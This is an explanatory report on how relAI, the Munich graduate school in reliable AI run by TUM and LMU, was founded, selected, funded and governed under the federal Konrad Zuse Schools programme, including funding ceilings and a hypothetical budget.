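# relAI, the Konrad Zuse School in Munich: how it was founded, selected, funded and governed

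## The federal programme behind the Konrad Zuse Schools

relAI, the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI, is a graduate school in Munich for master's students and doctoral candidates. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU Munich) run it jointly, and its subject is how to make artificial intelligence reliable. It is one of three Konrad Zuse Schools, AI graduate schools that the German federal government has paid for since 2022 under a single programme. They bear the name of the inventor Konrad Zuse, who built a working programmable computer in 1941.

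The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), which administers the programme, lists the school's four reliability themes in its profile *Zuse School relAI*: safety (AI tools that cause no harm), security (systems that withstand attacks and leaks), privacy (the confidentiality of data) and responsibility (building social norms and ethical principles into AI systems). The school grew out of a policy on skilled labour rather than one on AI safety.

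### Who does what

The federal research ministry funds the Konrad Zuse Schools. When the programme began, it was called the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF). In a decree of 6 May 2025, published in the federal law gazette (*Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers*, 2025), Chancellor Friedrich Merz renamed it the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR) and moved responsibility for school and vocational education to the family ministry. The Konrad Zuse Schools stayed with the research ministry, which the DAAD names as the source of their funding on its current programme page, *Context and programme objectives*.

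The DAAD ran the competition and distributes the money. It is an association of German universities and their student bodies, and its core funding comes from the Federal Foreign Office, according to the imprint of its *Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence*. The money for the Zuse Schools comes from a different ministry. The DAAD mainly works on international exchange, which helps to explain why an AI training programme puts so much weight on recruiting abroad.

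Each grant goes to a lead university under rules set out in the DAAD's call for applications, *Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence 2022-2027* (2021). Only recognised German state institutions of higher education could apply. The applicant became the school's lead and may transfer part of the grant to German partners in its network. TUM is the lead university for relAI, although LMU Munich shares in running the school.

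Fellows do the teaching and supervision. The DAAD used this term for two groups: researchers from several universities and research institutes who have a proven academic record and an interest in innovative teaching, and representatives of corporate research and development departments. Colleagues from abroad can join as associated fellows. Fellows keep their posts elsewhere and belong to the school as teachers, supervisors or mentors. relAI had 33 academic fellows when the DAAD compiled the school's profile.

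### From the AI strategy to the call

The programme goes back to the federal AI strategy, which three ministries (research, economic affairs and labour) drafted and the cabinet adopted on 15 November 2018. One of the fourteen goals in the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) covers research and includes "attracting and holding on to the best talents in AI" and considerably expanding training. The government named two measures, at least 100 additional AI professorships and a programme to support junior researchers and strengthen teaching. The second measure was meant to bring back German experts working abroad and offer good conditions to doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers from other countries. One reason for public action was that companies could often offer AI researchers much better terms than publicly funded institutions. The government wanted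 to compete by offering career prospects as well as salaries.

Two years later, in its update of the strategy, the German Federal Government (2020) announced a dedicated DAAD programme for master's students and doctoral candidates that would draw young international researchers to selected courses. The plan takes up a single sentence in the chapter on "minds", the government's heading for technical expertise, but the government made a longer case for it. Of the German businesses that used AI in 2019, 30% had AI vacancies. They filled 47% of these posts as planned and 11% late or with someone other than the preferred candidate, while 43% stayed empty. The government also cited a talent report that showed a net outflow of AI experts with doctorates, and it described doctoral candidates and outstanding master's students as "the professors of tomorrow".

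These figures are better evidence of the problem than of the need for graduate schools to solve it. They do not distinguish posts that need a doctorate from posts that need a competent programmer, and three graduate schools can add only a small number of highly trained people. SECAI, the school in Dresden and Leipzig, had 31 doctoral students and clinician scientists in 2024. The schools' work relates more closely to the outflow of doctorate holders.

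The DAAD opened the competition on 21 July 2021, according to the date on the release carried by EuropaWire (2021). In that release, *Konrad Zuse Schools for AI talent made in Germany*, the education and research minister Anja Karliczek called skilled workers and managers "an absolutely crucial competitive factor" in AI. She wanted to train such experts in Germany and offer programmes that would attract young academics from abroad. The DAAD's president, Joybrato Mukherjee, added the aim of keeping them in both universities and industry.

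Ten months later, after a two-stage selection, the DAAD announced the three winning consortia in *Konrad Zuse Schools* (2022). Karliczek's successor, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, put the aim more bluntly: she wanted the best minds from around the world to train in Germany "and stay here". The programme's purpose had stayed the same although the ministry had passed to a different party. At the launch, the DAAD had spoken of narrowing the gap to the world leaders in AI, whereas Stark-Watzinger described Germany as already a world leader and credited the schools with securing that position.

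### Outputs, outcomes and impacts

The DAAD built the programme on a results framework, a planning method common among public funders. It has three levels. Outputs are the direct results of what a school does. Outcomes are the changes that those results should bring about, and they serve as the programme's formal objectives. Impacts are the long-term effects to which the programme should contribute, along with much else that no school controls. The DAAD worked from the top down, deriving the outcomes from the impacts and then naming the outputs that would produce them. There are five items at each level:

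| Level | What the DAAD wanted |
|---|---|
| Outputs | National and international visibility; new or improved study and research programmes in AI; research achievements, and communication of them; a full programme of preparation, supervision and networking; firmer links across sites between academia and industry |
| Outcomes | Schools with a recognised name for cutting-edge research; students and doctoral candidates who complete their education; graduates with the qualifications for AI posts in academia and industry; working research networks; plans for the schools' continuation |
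| Impacts | A clearer profile for the universities in research-based AI teaching; researchers and expertise to meet demand in Germany; closer ties and more knowledge transfer between academia and industry; international exchange and a stronger appeal for Germany as a place for AI research; a higher standing for AI in research, teaching, industry and society |

Under the reasoning in the table, for example, a school develops a joint curriculum and a supervision scheme, its students graduate with the qualifications for AI jobs, and Germany then has more of the researchers it needs. Every school had to contribute to all five outcomes, though it could give them different weights, and had to translate them into its own objectives with measurable indicators. Monitoring was to start with the funding. The DAAD also undertook to evaluate whether the model could last. According to TU Dresden's *SECAI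 celebrates its 3rd anniversary* (2025), the agency IMAP and outside experts visited SECAI in summer 2025 to assess the programme's effectiveness and sustainability.

The last step in this chain is the weak one, because graduates with the right qualifications meet German demand only if they stay in Germany, and none of the five outcomes requires that. The DAAD did address retention elsewhere. It said in the preamble that Germany should attract and retain the best talent, and in the selection criteria it asked for a plan for tying young researchers to German academia and industry. It went further on recruitment, saying that students from abroad should make up at least half of those who receive scholarships or jobs, because attracting talented researchers from other countries was "the main aim".

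AI safety is not among the fifteen items. The closest the call comes is a remark in the preamble that legal and ethical issues matter in many fields that use AI. The competition was open to all AI-related disciplines, and the DAAD asked for an innovative topic with long-term prospects. The strategy behind the programme included work on trustworthy AI, but under separate measures. In 2018 the German Federal Government promised research on explainable systems as one such measure, citing public trust as the reason. The annex to the 2020 update listed the government's initiatives with the DAAD under "minds", and a funding initiative for reliable and trustworthy AI and more research on safety, security and robustness under "research".

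On its current programme page, the DAAD says the national strategy aims to develop AI with a focus on trustworthiness, ethical standards and European values. The long-term aims it lists for the schools themselves, however, are still the universities' profile in AI teaching, careers for highly qualified specialists and the transfer of knowledge.

So the Munich applicants brought reliability into the programme by choosing it as their topic. Their case for it also suited a programme about competitiveness, because it presented safety as a condition for getting AI into use. In *Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in reliable AI*, TUM describes the lack of reliability as a serious concern that limits the adoption of AI by industry and society. Stephan Günnemann, the TUM professor of machine learning who speaks for relAI, similarly told the DAAD in an interview that people will not want to use AI methods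 unless these are secure and reliable. The applicants' statements cannot show whether this argument swayed the selection committee.

### What was meant to be new

Germany already had many doctoral programmes in 2021, and applicants had to explain how their school would differ from them. The DAAD itself cited three design features that set the schools apart.

Support was to run without a break from the master's degree to the doctorate. Master's students would receive scholarships and doctoral candidates would receive jobs, with doctoral scholarships only in exceptional cases. The DAAD now says a master's student can have up to two years of funding and then, if the work is excellent, move into a doctoral post paid on the public-sector scale TV-L E13 for up to three years. Linking the two stages plausibly also helps retain good students from abroad, who would otherwise be applying around the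 world at the end of their master's degree. In the DAAD's presentation of the schools, Nil Ayday recounts joining relAI in its first cohort of master's students and going on to a doctorate there. The DAAD also allowed an equal number of students without funding from the schools to take part in supervision and events.

Mentors were to come from industry as well as from universities. The DAAD expected them to give the schools a practical focus and widen graduates' choice of careers. At relAI, master's students can write their thesis with a company, and the DAAD counts Allianz, BMW, Google and Siemens among the school's industry partners. Günnemann argued that companies know the real problems and that many students do not know how many uses AI has. In an interview during the school's first months, he described close cooperation with companies on testing the school's methods as a medium-term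 plan.

The third feature was work across several sites. This reflected how German research is distributed: in 2018 the Federal Government had rejected a single national AI cluster because the country's expertise was spread across many places. The Zuse Schools were meant to connect some of these places through shared teaching, summer schools, company visits and supervision by people at different institutions. Stefan Roth, who heads the school in Darmstadt, also made an argument about reputation. He told the DAAD for its article *Zuse Schools fördern KI-Toptalente* (2022) that German and European researchers could match their rivals in quality but often lacked visibility next to the large numbers of researchers in North America and Asia. Markus Krötzsch, who heads SECAI, valued the schools' flexibility, which tightly defined research projects seldom allow.

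### Three schools compared

The winning consortia read "across several sites" very differently.

| School | Lead university | Partners | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA (Learning and Intelligent Systems) | TU Darmstadt | Universities in Berlin, Freiburg, Heidelberg, Munich, Saarbrücken and Tübingen; Max Planck and Fraunhofer institutes; two life-science centres | Machine learning |
| SECAI (Embedded Composite Artificial Intelligence) | TU Dresden | Leipzig University; a Max Planck institute; research centres for electronics, digital health and computing | New AI methods and hardware, with a focus on medicine |
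| relAI (Reliable AI) | TUM | LMU Munich; two Fraunhofer institutes; Helmholtz Munich | Reliability of AI |

ELIZA is the broadest of the Konrad Zuse Schools. It is a common graduate school for seven German units of ELLIS, an existing European network of machine-learning researchers. According to ELLIS's *ELIZA selected to establish a Konrad Zuse School of Excellence* (2022), the school started with 14 academic partners, including Darmstadt, and 48 academic fellows, 35 of whom were already ELLIS fellows. Its research covers the foundations of machine learning, including computer vision and language processing, as well as large-scale systems, autonomous machines and uses in other sciences.

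SECAI has a narrower and more technical focus, reflected in its name. "Composite" refers to combining statistical AI, which learns patterns from data, with symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and concepts. According to the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences (2022), one of the partners, "embedded" refers to the link between AI and microelectronics or smart medical devices. For instance, SECAI researchers work on SpiNNaker2, an energy-efficient chip that could process video from an operating theatre in real time.

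relAI takes a property of AI systems as its subject where the other two take methods or machines. Its fellows study the mathematical and algorithmic foundations of reliability and apply them in medicine and healthcare, in robotics and interacting systems, and in algorithmic decision-making. A fourth field, on learning and instruction, is in preparation, according to the DAAD. It is also the most compact of the three. Its two universities share a metropolitan area, and its founding research partners include the Fraunhofer institutes for cognitive systems and for applied and integrated security. For relAI, then, crossing sites mostly means crossing institutions in and around Munich, with travel further afield left to a network of partners abroad that includes centres at Stanford and Princeton.

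TUM belongs to two of the three schools, as lead university of relAI and as a partner in ELIZA. The two schools' subjects also overlap, since much of the work on reliable AI is work on machine learning. Günnemann told the DAAD that the Munich applicants had meant to cooperate with the other schools from the application phase onward, through joint workshops and fairs. He said that he and his colleagues in ELIZA worked closely together in any case.

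## How Munich applied and was selected, 2021 to 2022

The DAAD opened the competition on 21 July 2021 and asked universities for expressions of interest by 22 October. Shortlisted consortia had until 15 March 2022 to submit a full proposal, and the DAAD announced the three winners on 18 May 2022. TUM was the applicant for Munich in both rounds.

### Who could apply

Research institutes and companies could join a bid, but only a German university could submit one. The English version of the DAAD's call limited this to state institutions, while the German version of July 2021 also admitted state-recognised universities, which can be private. Universities of applied sciences, which teach more practical degrees, were eligible under both versions, as was TUM, a state university.

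The university's leadership had to endorse the bid. The call did not bar universities from joining more than one consortium, so TUM could also be a partner in Darmstadt's bid.

### From eighteen bids to three

For the first round, applicants wrote a project outline with their plans for training, research and supervision. They added a provisional budget and a list of fellows, including people they still hoped to recruit, especially from industry. Letters of interest from fellows and their employers were optional. Applicants had to consider all the selection criteria but did not have to address each in detail. The DAAD told them to enter one euro as a placeholder in its online portal, because the portal would not submit an application with an empty financing plan.

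The full proposal had to set out how the institutions would work together and govern the school. Applicants also had to supply cooperation agreements between the institutions, written commitments of interest from the fellows and sample curricula. The DAAD accepted no corrections after the deadline, even to the budget, and excluded incomplete applications.

The DAAD appointed one selection committee to judge both rounds. According to the call, it would consist of academics from universities and research organisations such as the Max Planck Society, and business would be represented by members from the Stifterverband, an association through which companies support research and education. The description did not include the federal ministry that funded the programme. In the final round, the committee would read the proposals and hear the applicants present them in person. The DAAD did not name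 the members in the call or explain what would happen if a member's own organisation belonged to a bidding consortium. Such a conflict was possible because Max Planck institutes were partners in the Darmstadt and Dresden bids, though not in Munich's. The DAAD may well have had general rules for such cases.

Eighteen consortia submitted expressions of interest. Six reached the second round, within the DAAD's planned range of five to seven, and three received grants. These figures come from the DAAD's announcement as it appears in Kooperation International's *More international AI specialists for Germany*. The first round, which judged bids on an outline, was therefore more selective than the second.

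The decision came nine weeks after the deadline for full proposals, and funding could begin six weeks after that, on 1 July 2022.

### What the committee had to judge

The criteria fall into four groups, and the DAAD published no weights for them. It set one precondition, the "innovative breadth and excellence of the participants".

One group dealt with planning. The indicators that each school chose for the programme's objectives had to be SMART, usually spelled out as specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The DAAD's forms for the outline, *Projektskizze (Stufe 1)*, and the full proposal, *Projektbeschreibung (Stufe 2)*, both begin by listing the programme's objectives.

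Another group of criteria covered academic quality. The DAAD wanted a new AI topic that would stay relevant for a long time, ideally interdisciplinary training, and proven researchers from several disciplines. It also wanted fellows from industry. According to the DAAD's *Information for fellows from science and industry* (2021), a one-page sheet from December 2021, between the two deadlines, fellows were to help design the curriculum, advise on theses, offer internships, spot exceptional students and organise summer schools and company visits. The sheet lists the same duties for professors and company researchers, which is a lot to ask of someone with a full-time job in industry.

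The longest group, with ten points, concerns cooperation; no other group has more than four. Applicants had to show that the school would differ clearly from existing graduate programmes or, if it did not, present a plan for building those programmes into it. They also needed proof that students could sit final examinations, and firm agreements with universities and companies. The first students and doctoral candidates had to start by the winter semester of 2022/23, with a guaranteed second intake a year later. Three points require "existing concepts" for teaching across sites, matching students with supervisors, and giving students in different places a common identity. This wording favours applicants who have already worked together over those who would meet for the first time in the school.

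Under the last group of requirements, applicants had to explain how they would retain graduates in Germany, communicate their results and keep the school going after federal funding ended. They also had to be willing to contribute teaching material to the AI Campus, an online learning platform that the ministry supported.

### The Munich consortium

The DAAD listed only five institutions in the winning Munich bid: the two universities, the two Fraunhofer institutes and Helmholtz Munich, a centre for health research.

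The universities described a much larger network. LMU's *Reliable knowledge about reliable AI* (2022) reported more than 20 partners from research and industry, including AI centres at New York University and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and the reinsurer Munich Re. TUM (2022) counted over 15 partners in industry alone.

The DAAD's later profile of the school lists 17 industry partners, but only 13 are companies. The other four are three Fraunhofer institutes and UnternehmerTUM, a start-up centre linked to TUM. If TUM counted the same way in 2022, the bid had fewer companies behind it than the industrial figure in the press release suggests. Partner companies are also different from industry fellows, and neither university said in its announcement how many industry fellows the bid had.

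The evidence on cooperation is better. relAI did not create a new degree. Master's students need a place on an ordinary course at TUM or LMU to hold a relAI scholarship, and doctoral candidates enrol at whichever of the two universities employs their supervising fellow, as EuroTech Universities (2022) explained in an early call for applicants. The Munich applicants could therefore meet the requirement for final examinations with very little extra effort. TUM (2023) later described the programme as a complement to existing teaching, which suggests that the applicants relied at least partly on the second option in the call, building on existing programmes.

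They also appear to have met the deadline for the first intake. In early October 2022, LMU's *Kick-off relAI* (2022) announced that the first master's students and doctoral candidates would start that month, less than five months after the award. In an interview after the funding began, Günnemann told the DAAD that he and his colleagues were still fine-tuning the curriculum for the coming semester. The Munich Data Science Institute (MDSI), the TUM institute that houses the school's office, was helping with the setup until relAI had its own team. The rushed timetable also made the programme's main aim harder to achieve, because it left very little time to recruit students from abroad for the first year.

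### What "reliable" meant

In a short statement on the website of the Munich Data Science Institute, the applicants argue that unreliability holds back the use of AI. They call safety, security and privacy "essential prerequisites" wherever AI serves the public interest. For example, robots must not endanger life, and data must stay confidential. The remaining aspect, responsibility, appears by name in the school's early calls for doctoral candidates. The applicants express a similar idea in their statement when they promise experts who monitor AI's effects on society.

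A model that helps doctors read scans shows how the four aspects differ. If it misses a tumour, that is a safety failure. If someone can trick it into a wrong diagnosis by slightly altering an image, that is a security weakness, because the danger comes from an attacker rather than from the model's ordinary errors. If it reveals details of the patients whose scans it was trained on, it has a privacy problem. If it works well for most patients but badly for one group, that is a question of responsibility, because the developers have to decide what fair treatment requires and build it in.

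When LMU announced the award, it asked a more technical question, which was how to make sure that a self-learning algorithm reaches correct decisions because it has learned the right thing. Good test results are not enough to show this, since a model can give the right answer for a bad reason and then fail when circumstances change. LMU named medicine and autonomous driving as the sensitive cases. Both universities had in mind systems that people would soon use in hospitals, vehicles and offices. When announcing the school, neither mentioned the possibility that very capable AI might escape human control, which is what many researchers now mean by AI safety.

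According to TUM, all four aspects apply in the school's work on foundations and in each of its three original domains: medicine, robotics and algorithmic decision-making. The topic gave mathematicians, computer scientists, doctors and engineers a reason to be in the same school, and the criteria favoured that mix. A later addition, learning and instruction, was absent from the December 2022 call for doctoral candidates, but relAI offered it as a research area in the call that Afroscientric's *PhD Positions in Reliable AI* (2025) reproduced.

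### Why Munich won

Neither the Munich proposal nor the reviewers' reasons are public, and the DAAD did not name the fifteen unsuccessful consortia in its announcement. The documents show only that Munich submitted a bid on reliable AI with five core institutions, that it passed two rounds, and that the committee was supposed to apply the criteria above.

Readiness is the best-supported explanation for Munich's selection. The criteria favoured consortia that could start within months, and Munich had two large universities with degree programmes in place and an institute able to run the school from the first day. After the result, TUM's president, Thomas Hofmann, called it "a clear boost" to the MDSI, so the university evidently saw the school as an addition to something it was already building. The other winners also had existing foundations. ELIZA grew out of a European network, and several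 established research centres backed SECAI. But the same was probably true of many bids that failed. Without the list of unsuccessful bids, nobody can tell whether readiness distinguished the winners or was only a minimum requirement.

When the DAAD asked Günnemann what distinguished relAI as a graduate school, he answered that the focus on reliability was "decisive, and what sets us apart". He was promoting a school that had already won, and was not describing the committee's deliberations. Still, the topic does fit the call. It was narrow enough to be recognisable and unlikely to go out of date by 2027, because reliability has to be examined again with every new generation of AI systems. The three winning subjects also differ enough that the committee may have wanted a balanced set, but the DAAD had listed no such criterion.

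All three lead institutions are technical universities. The DAAD named no universities of applied sciences among the partners, although they were eligible to apply. Few of them may have done so, which makes it hard to tell from the results what kind of university the committee preferred.

The Munich bid looks weaker than its rivals on geography. The DAAD's call repeatedly asked for work across different locations, but Munich's core institutions were all in or around one city. The short distances did make its plans for shared teaching and joint supervision more plausible. The committee either accepted cooperation between neighbouring institutions as sufficient or found enough elsewhere in the proposal to compensate.

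## What the grant pays, for how long and on what conditions

### Five and a half years under an annual ceiling

The DAAD set the same financial terms for all three schools before it knew who would run them. Funding could start on 1 July 2022 at the earliest and has to end by 31 December 2027. In its call, the DAAD also set an annual ceiling, the most that one school may receive in a given budget year:

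| Budget year | Annual ceiling per school | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €0.6 million | €0.6 million |
| 2023 | €1.7 million | €2.3 million |
| 2024 | €2.5 million | €4.8 million |
| 2025 | €3.0 million | €7.8 million |
| 2026 | €3.0 million | €10.8 million |
| 2027 | €3.0 million | €13.8 million |

The final total equals the amount that LMU said the ministry was providing for the Munich school up to 2027, so LMU probably announced the most that relAI could get rather than a budget based on Munich's own plans. TU Dresden (2022) put the DAAD's funding for SECAI at €13.2 million from mid-2022 to the end of 2027, which is €0.6 million below the maximum. Both universities were describing money promised at the start, not money spent.

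A doctoral post lasts up to three years, so a full-length post had to begin by 1 January 2025 for the grant to cover all of it. A candidate who started a three-year post in October 2025 will have nine months left when the grant ends. The full path from master's student to doctorate takes five years, with two on a scholarship and three in a post. Only students who started in autumn 2022 can take all five years within the funding period. If later students don't finish before the grant ends, the school has to find other money for the last part.

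### How the ceilings fit the programme's budget

Three schools at the ceiling would cost €41.4 million by the end of 2027, but the DAAD announced much less. When it opened the competition in 2021, it said about €25 million would be available. *More talented AI specialists for Germany*, its May 2022 announcement of the winners, gave the figure as €24 million "over the coming years". Both times, the DAAD also said each school would receive up to €3 million a year in the medium term. At that rate, three schools would use up €24 million in under three years.

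One explanation is that the €24 million was meant only for the early years. Three schools funded at the ceiling would have received €23.4 million by the end of 2025, close to that total. In October 2022 the DAAD also wrote that the ministry was providing the €24 million "zunächst" ("initially" or "for now"), which would fit a first instalment. This is still an inference, because the DAAD did not say in these announcements which years the money covered.

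A later statement by the federal government counts against it. In December 2025, in reply to written questions from Green members of parliament, the government put federal funding for the Konrad Zuse Schools at about €25 million for 2021 to 2027 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Strategien und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Nutzung künstlicher Intelligenz*, 2025). Taken literally, this is about 60% of the combined ceilings. But the sums that LMU and TU Dresden announced for two of the schools already total €27 million, without counting ELIZA.

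So at least one of these figures does not mean what it seems to mean. The universities may have announced maximum sums that the DAAD never intended to pay in full, or the government may have repeated the original 2021 budget without adding money approved later. The second seems somewhat more likely, because the €25 million matches the figure from the launch and the government counted from 2021, when no school could yet receive anything. In the same answer, the government gave separate figures for a programme that brings leading AI professors to Germany: about €45 million for 2020 to 2025 and about €40 million planned for 2026 to 2031. It gave no such breakdown for the Zuse Schools.

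The DAAD's accounts do not break down actual spending by programme. Its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025), groups all the research ministry's programmes together, with €153.9 million available and €145.6 million spent in 2024. Three schools at the 2024 ceiling would have accounted for €7.5 million, or about 5% of that spending. The DAAD lists its administrative costs for the ministry's programmes separately, and it is unclear whether the €25 million includes any of them. Neither the accounts nor the government's answer gives relAI's own spending, so €13.8 million should be read as an upper limit.

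### What the money may buy

The grant takes the form of full financing. The DAAD covers all eligible costs up to the ceiling, and TUM, as lead university, does not have to add a share of its own. Costs are eligible if they are necessary for the project and appropriate to it. The DAAD gave a long list of examples in the call, along with some restrictions:

| Purpose | What the grant can pay for | Restrictions |
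|---|---|---|
| Staff | Doctoral candidates, other academic staff, student assistants and administrators | Annual bonuses only if the payment date falls within the approved period |
| Fellows | Fees for extra teaching, supervision, assessment and organisation | Generally no fees for the grant recipient's own employees |
| Teaching | New courses and digital materials, language courses, training for fellows | One common platform across sites for digital modules |
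| Travel and events | Summer schools, company visits, conferences, selection interviews | Economy rules, or public-sector travel rules for staff |
| Equipment | Consumables, rented devices, software licences; hardware for in-house IT work in justified cases | No basic equipment and no mainframe use |
| Publicity | Advertising, publications, translations | No interpreters and no gifts for guests |

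Although the grant provides full financing, the DAAD expected the school's hosts to provide offices, laboratories, video-conferencing systems and platforms for digital exchange. TUM's professors teach and supervise without an extra fee, whereas the school can pay a fellow from a company for the same work. If a professor who leads the project gets a lighter teaching load, the grant can pay for a substitute.

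The grant does not cover mainframe use, which seems odd for an AI programme. The German word in the call, "Großrechnerbenutzung", means the use of large computers, and an auditor could plausibly apply it to supercomputers. In that case, doctoral candidates who need to train a large model have to get computing time from a supervisor's budget or a public computing centre. The programme pays mainly for people, and the schools' partners have to supply much of the resources they need for their work.

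TUM's right to pass on part of the grant to German partners matters because LMU employs some of the doctoral candidates. The two versions of the call contradict each other on whether partners may spend transferred money on travel and accommodation. The English version of June 2021 lists these costs, then makes "the above expenses" ineligible for partners that receive a transfer. The German version of July 2021 makes them eligible. The German text is later and makes more sense for a programme built on cooperation between sites, so the English sentence is probably a translation mistake or a rule that the DAAD dropped.

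Partners abroad cannot receive a share of the grant. But the school can pay for an associated fellow from another country to travel to a workshop or board meeting, if the fellow does not also receive a fee.

### What students receive

According to the DAAD, a master's student currently receives up to €992 a month for up to two years, or at most €23,808 in total. Doctoral candidates are employed at pay grade TV-L E13 for up to three years, with social benefits. The DAAD also says that the schools charge no tuition fees at either level.

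Scholarship holders from abroad can receive money for travel to Germany and back. They can claim one trip home during a scholarship of up to two years, or two trips if it lasts longer. Those who bring a spouse or children to Germany can get an additional family payment. German scholarship holders are not entitled to these benefits under the call, but both groups can receive support for a period of study or research in another country. The school may refund the travel costs of applicants who come for an interview.

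The DAAD wanted at least half of the recipients to come from abroad, both overall and among scholarship holders and employees separately. A school should therefore not fill its scholarships with foreign students while giving most of the better-paid doctoral posts to Germans. The DAAD wrote "should" rather than "must" and named no penalty for falling short.

The German call's word for "students from abroad" is "Bildungsausländer", the usual term in German higher education for foreign nationals who qualified for university outside Germany. A Turkish citizen who finished school in Munich therefore does not count towards the half, and neither does a German citizen who finished school in Istanbul.

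This makes it hard to check the rule against the only official figure. In the answer printed by the Bundestag, the government said that about 58% of the people funded in 2024 were foreign nationals, from 53 countries. The schools had by then supported 420 master's students and doctoral candidates since the programme began. The 58% is encouraging, but it combines all three schools, so relAI's share could be well above or below it. It also includes any foreign nationals who finished school in Germany and does not separate scholarships from jobs.

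### A worked example

This is a hypothetical example, not relAI's actual budget. Suppose a school takes in 15 master's students and 10 doctoral candidates every October. It pays each master's student the full scholarship for two years and employs each doctoral candidate full-time for three years. Once all places are full, it supports 30 people at each level.

Employing a doctoral candidate costs more than the salary, because the employer also pays social insurance contributions. The German Research Foundation, or DFG (2026), a large public funder of research, uses a flat rate of €81,600 a year for a full-time doctoral researcher in 2026, including the employer's contributions and the annual bonus. This rate seems about right for Bavaria, since Universität Regensburg's *Personalkostenansätze TV-L für mittelfinanziertes Personal* (2024), a list of guide values, lists a doctoral post on E13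 at €82,879.

At the DFG rate, 30 doctoral posts cost €2,448,000 a year. Thirty scholarships cost another €357,120, which brings the total to €2,805,120, or 94% of the €3 million ceiling. The posts account for nearly nine-tenths of it. The next table applies the same 2026 prices to a school that began in October 2022 and filled up one cohort at a time:

| Year | Doctoral posts, averaged over the year | Posts and scholarships | Annual ceiling | Left for everything else |
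|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.5 | €0.25 million | €0.6 million | €0.35 million |
| 2023 | 12.5 | €1.24 million | €1.7 million | €0.46 million |
| 2024 | 22.5 | €2.19 million | €2.5 million | €0.31 million |
| 2025 to 2027 | 30 | €2.81 million | €3.0 million | €0.19 million |

The DAAD's ceilings rise about as fast as such a school would grow. This may be why they start so low, although the DAAD did not explain how it chose them.

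After paying a coordinator at the DFG's postdoctoral rate of €88,200 and an administrator at €60,000, the school would have about €47,000 a year left from the amount in the last row for flights, family payments, summer schools, teaching materials and publicity. Pay is also rising, while the ceiling stays where the DAAD set it in 2021. The publisher Walhalla projects a 2.8% increase from April 2026 under the February 2026 pay deal (*Neue Entgelttabellen für die Beschäftigten der Länder*, 2026). Unless the DFG's rates already include this increase, it would add about €69,000 to the annual cost of the 30 posts, more than the €47,000 left over. A school of this size would have to hire fewer people, offer part-time posts or find other money.

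Three schools the size of the one in the example would cost €8.4 million a year, so the government's disputed total of €25 million for the programme would last about three years. That size is plausible, since TU Dresden said in 2022 that SECAI would finance up to 30 doctoral candidates and clinical researchers at a time. €25 million seems too little to pay for three such schools until the end of 2027, unless much of the money for the posts came from elsewhere. This is another reason to suspect that the government's figure is out of date or incomplete.

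### Reporting and evaluation

The schools have to plan and report by results as well as account for their costs. Each consortium submitted a planning summary with its application, listing its objectives and indicators. The DAAD supplied a guide and a list of possible indicators. For example, a school could count the doctorates finished by a certain date to show that doctoral candidates complete their education.

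The DAAD called this results-oriented monitoring and presented it as a way to help the schools plan and manage their work. It did not say in the call that a school would lose money for missing a target, so the requirement is fairly mild, at least on paper. A school that picks its own indicators also has some incentive to pick ones it expects to meet. The DAAD's planned evaluation is separate and covers the whole programme.

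The ministry also wants graduates to stay in Germany, which will be the hardest result to measure. A school can count its scholarships, courses and finished doctorates, but measuring retention requires following graduates for years after they leave the school. When the Green members of parliament asked the federal government what data it had on AI experts who trained in Germany and then moved abroad, it replied that it had none. Unless the schools or the DAAD track former students, the ministry will not know how many have stayed.

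## Who runs relAI, how it admits students and what happens after 2027

In his early interview with the DAAD, Günnemann said that relAI planned to eventually start an alumni network. He mainly wanted successful graduates to come back and contribute to the school, but the network could also help show who has stayed in Germany. Whether relAI builds it depends on a small group of professors in Munich and, after 2027, on funding that nobody has publicly promised.

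### The two directors

Stephan Günnemann directs the school for TUM and Gitta Kutyniok for LMU. Günnemann has been a professor at TUM since 2016 and executive director of the MDSI since October 2020, according to TUM's staff page. Much of his work is on machine learning for graphs, which are data about connected things, such as the atoms in a molecule or the members of a social network. He also studies how to make models robust. In 2018 he won a best-paper award at KDD, a leading data-mining conference, for work on adversarial attacks, which are attempts to trick a model. relAI now classes such attacks under "security".

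His career also fits the federal government's 2018 goal of bringing German experts back from abroad. He worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 2012 to early 2015, the first two years on DAAD scholarships. He then returned to Germany, worked in research at Siemens for five months and started his own group at TUM.

Kutyniok holds the Bavarian AI Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at LMU. In her profile *Gitta Kutyniok* on an LMU website, she says that her group tries to make AI reliable through a deep mathematical understanding of it, and to explain its results. She also reports a theoretical finding that digital hardware seriously limits AI, so her group has turned towards software for other machines, such as quantum computers and neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain. In February 2026 she became a fellow of ELLIS, the European network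 behind the ELIZA school, according to LMU's *Prof. Dr. Gitta Kutyniok elected ELLIS Fellow* (2026).

She had useful experience for the job. She sat on the executive board of the Berlin Mathematical School from 2012 to 2020, according to the European Academy of Sciences' *CV Gitta Kutyniok* (2025). Like relAI, it is a graduate school that several universities in one city run together.

When LMU announced the award in May 2022, it called Günnemann the spokesperson and Kutyniok the co-spokesperson. By October, LMU was calling them both directors, and TUM called them founding directors at the school's formal opening in 2023. The change from titles that ranked TUM first to equal ones may mean little, because "spokesperson" is the usual German title for the professor who leads a joint bid, and a bid needs a single lead. The DAAD still calls Günnemann the spokesperson in its profile of the school.

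Both directors still appear to be in office. Günnemann's staff page, which includes his courses for summer 2026, lists the directorship as a current position held since June 2022. The evidence for Kutyniok is slightly older. The European Academy of Sciences lists her as LMU's director of relAI since 2022. A TUM job notice from 2026 also refers to "the directors" in the plural.

### The assembly, the committee and the office

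The fellows elect the school's leadership. Günnemann told the DAAD that the first Fellow Assembly had brought all the founding members together and "saw the boards formally elected". He did not say which boards these were. The only one that LMU named in October 2022 is the steering committee, with four members besides the directors:

| Member | University | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Frauke Kreuter | LMU | Social data science and survey methods |
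| Eyke Hüllermeier | LMU | Machine learning |
| Sandra Hirche | TUM | Control and robotics |
| Daniel Rückert | TUM | AI in medicine |

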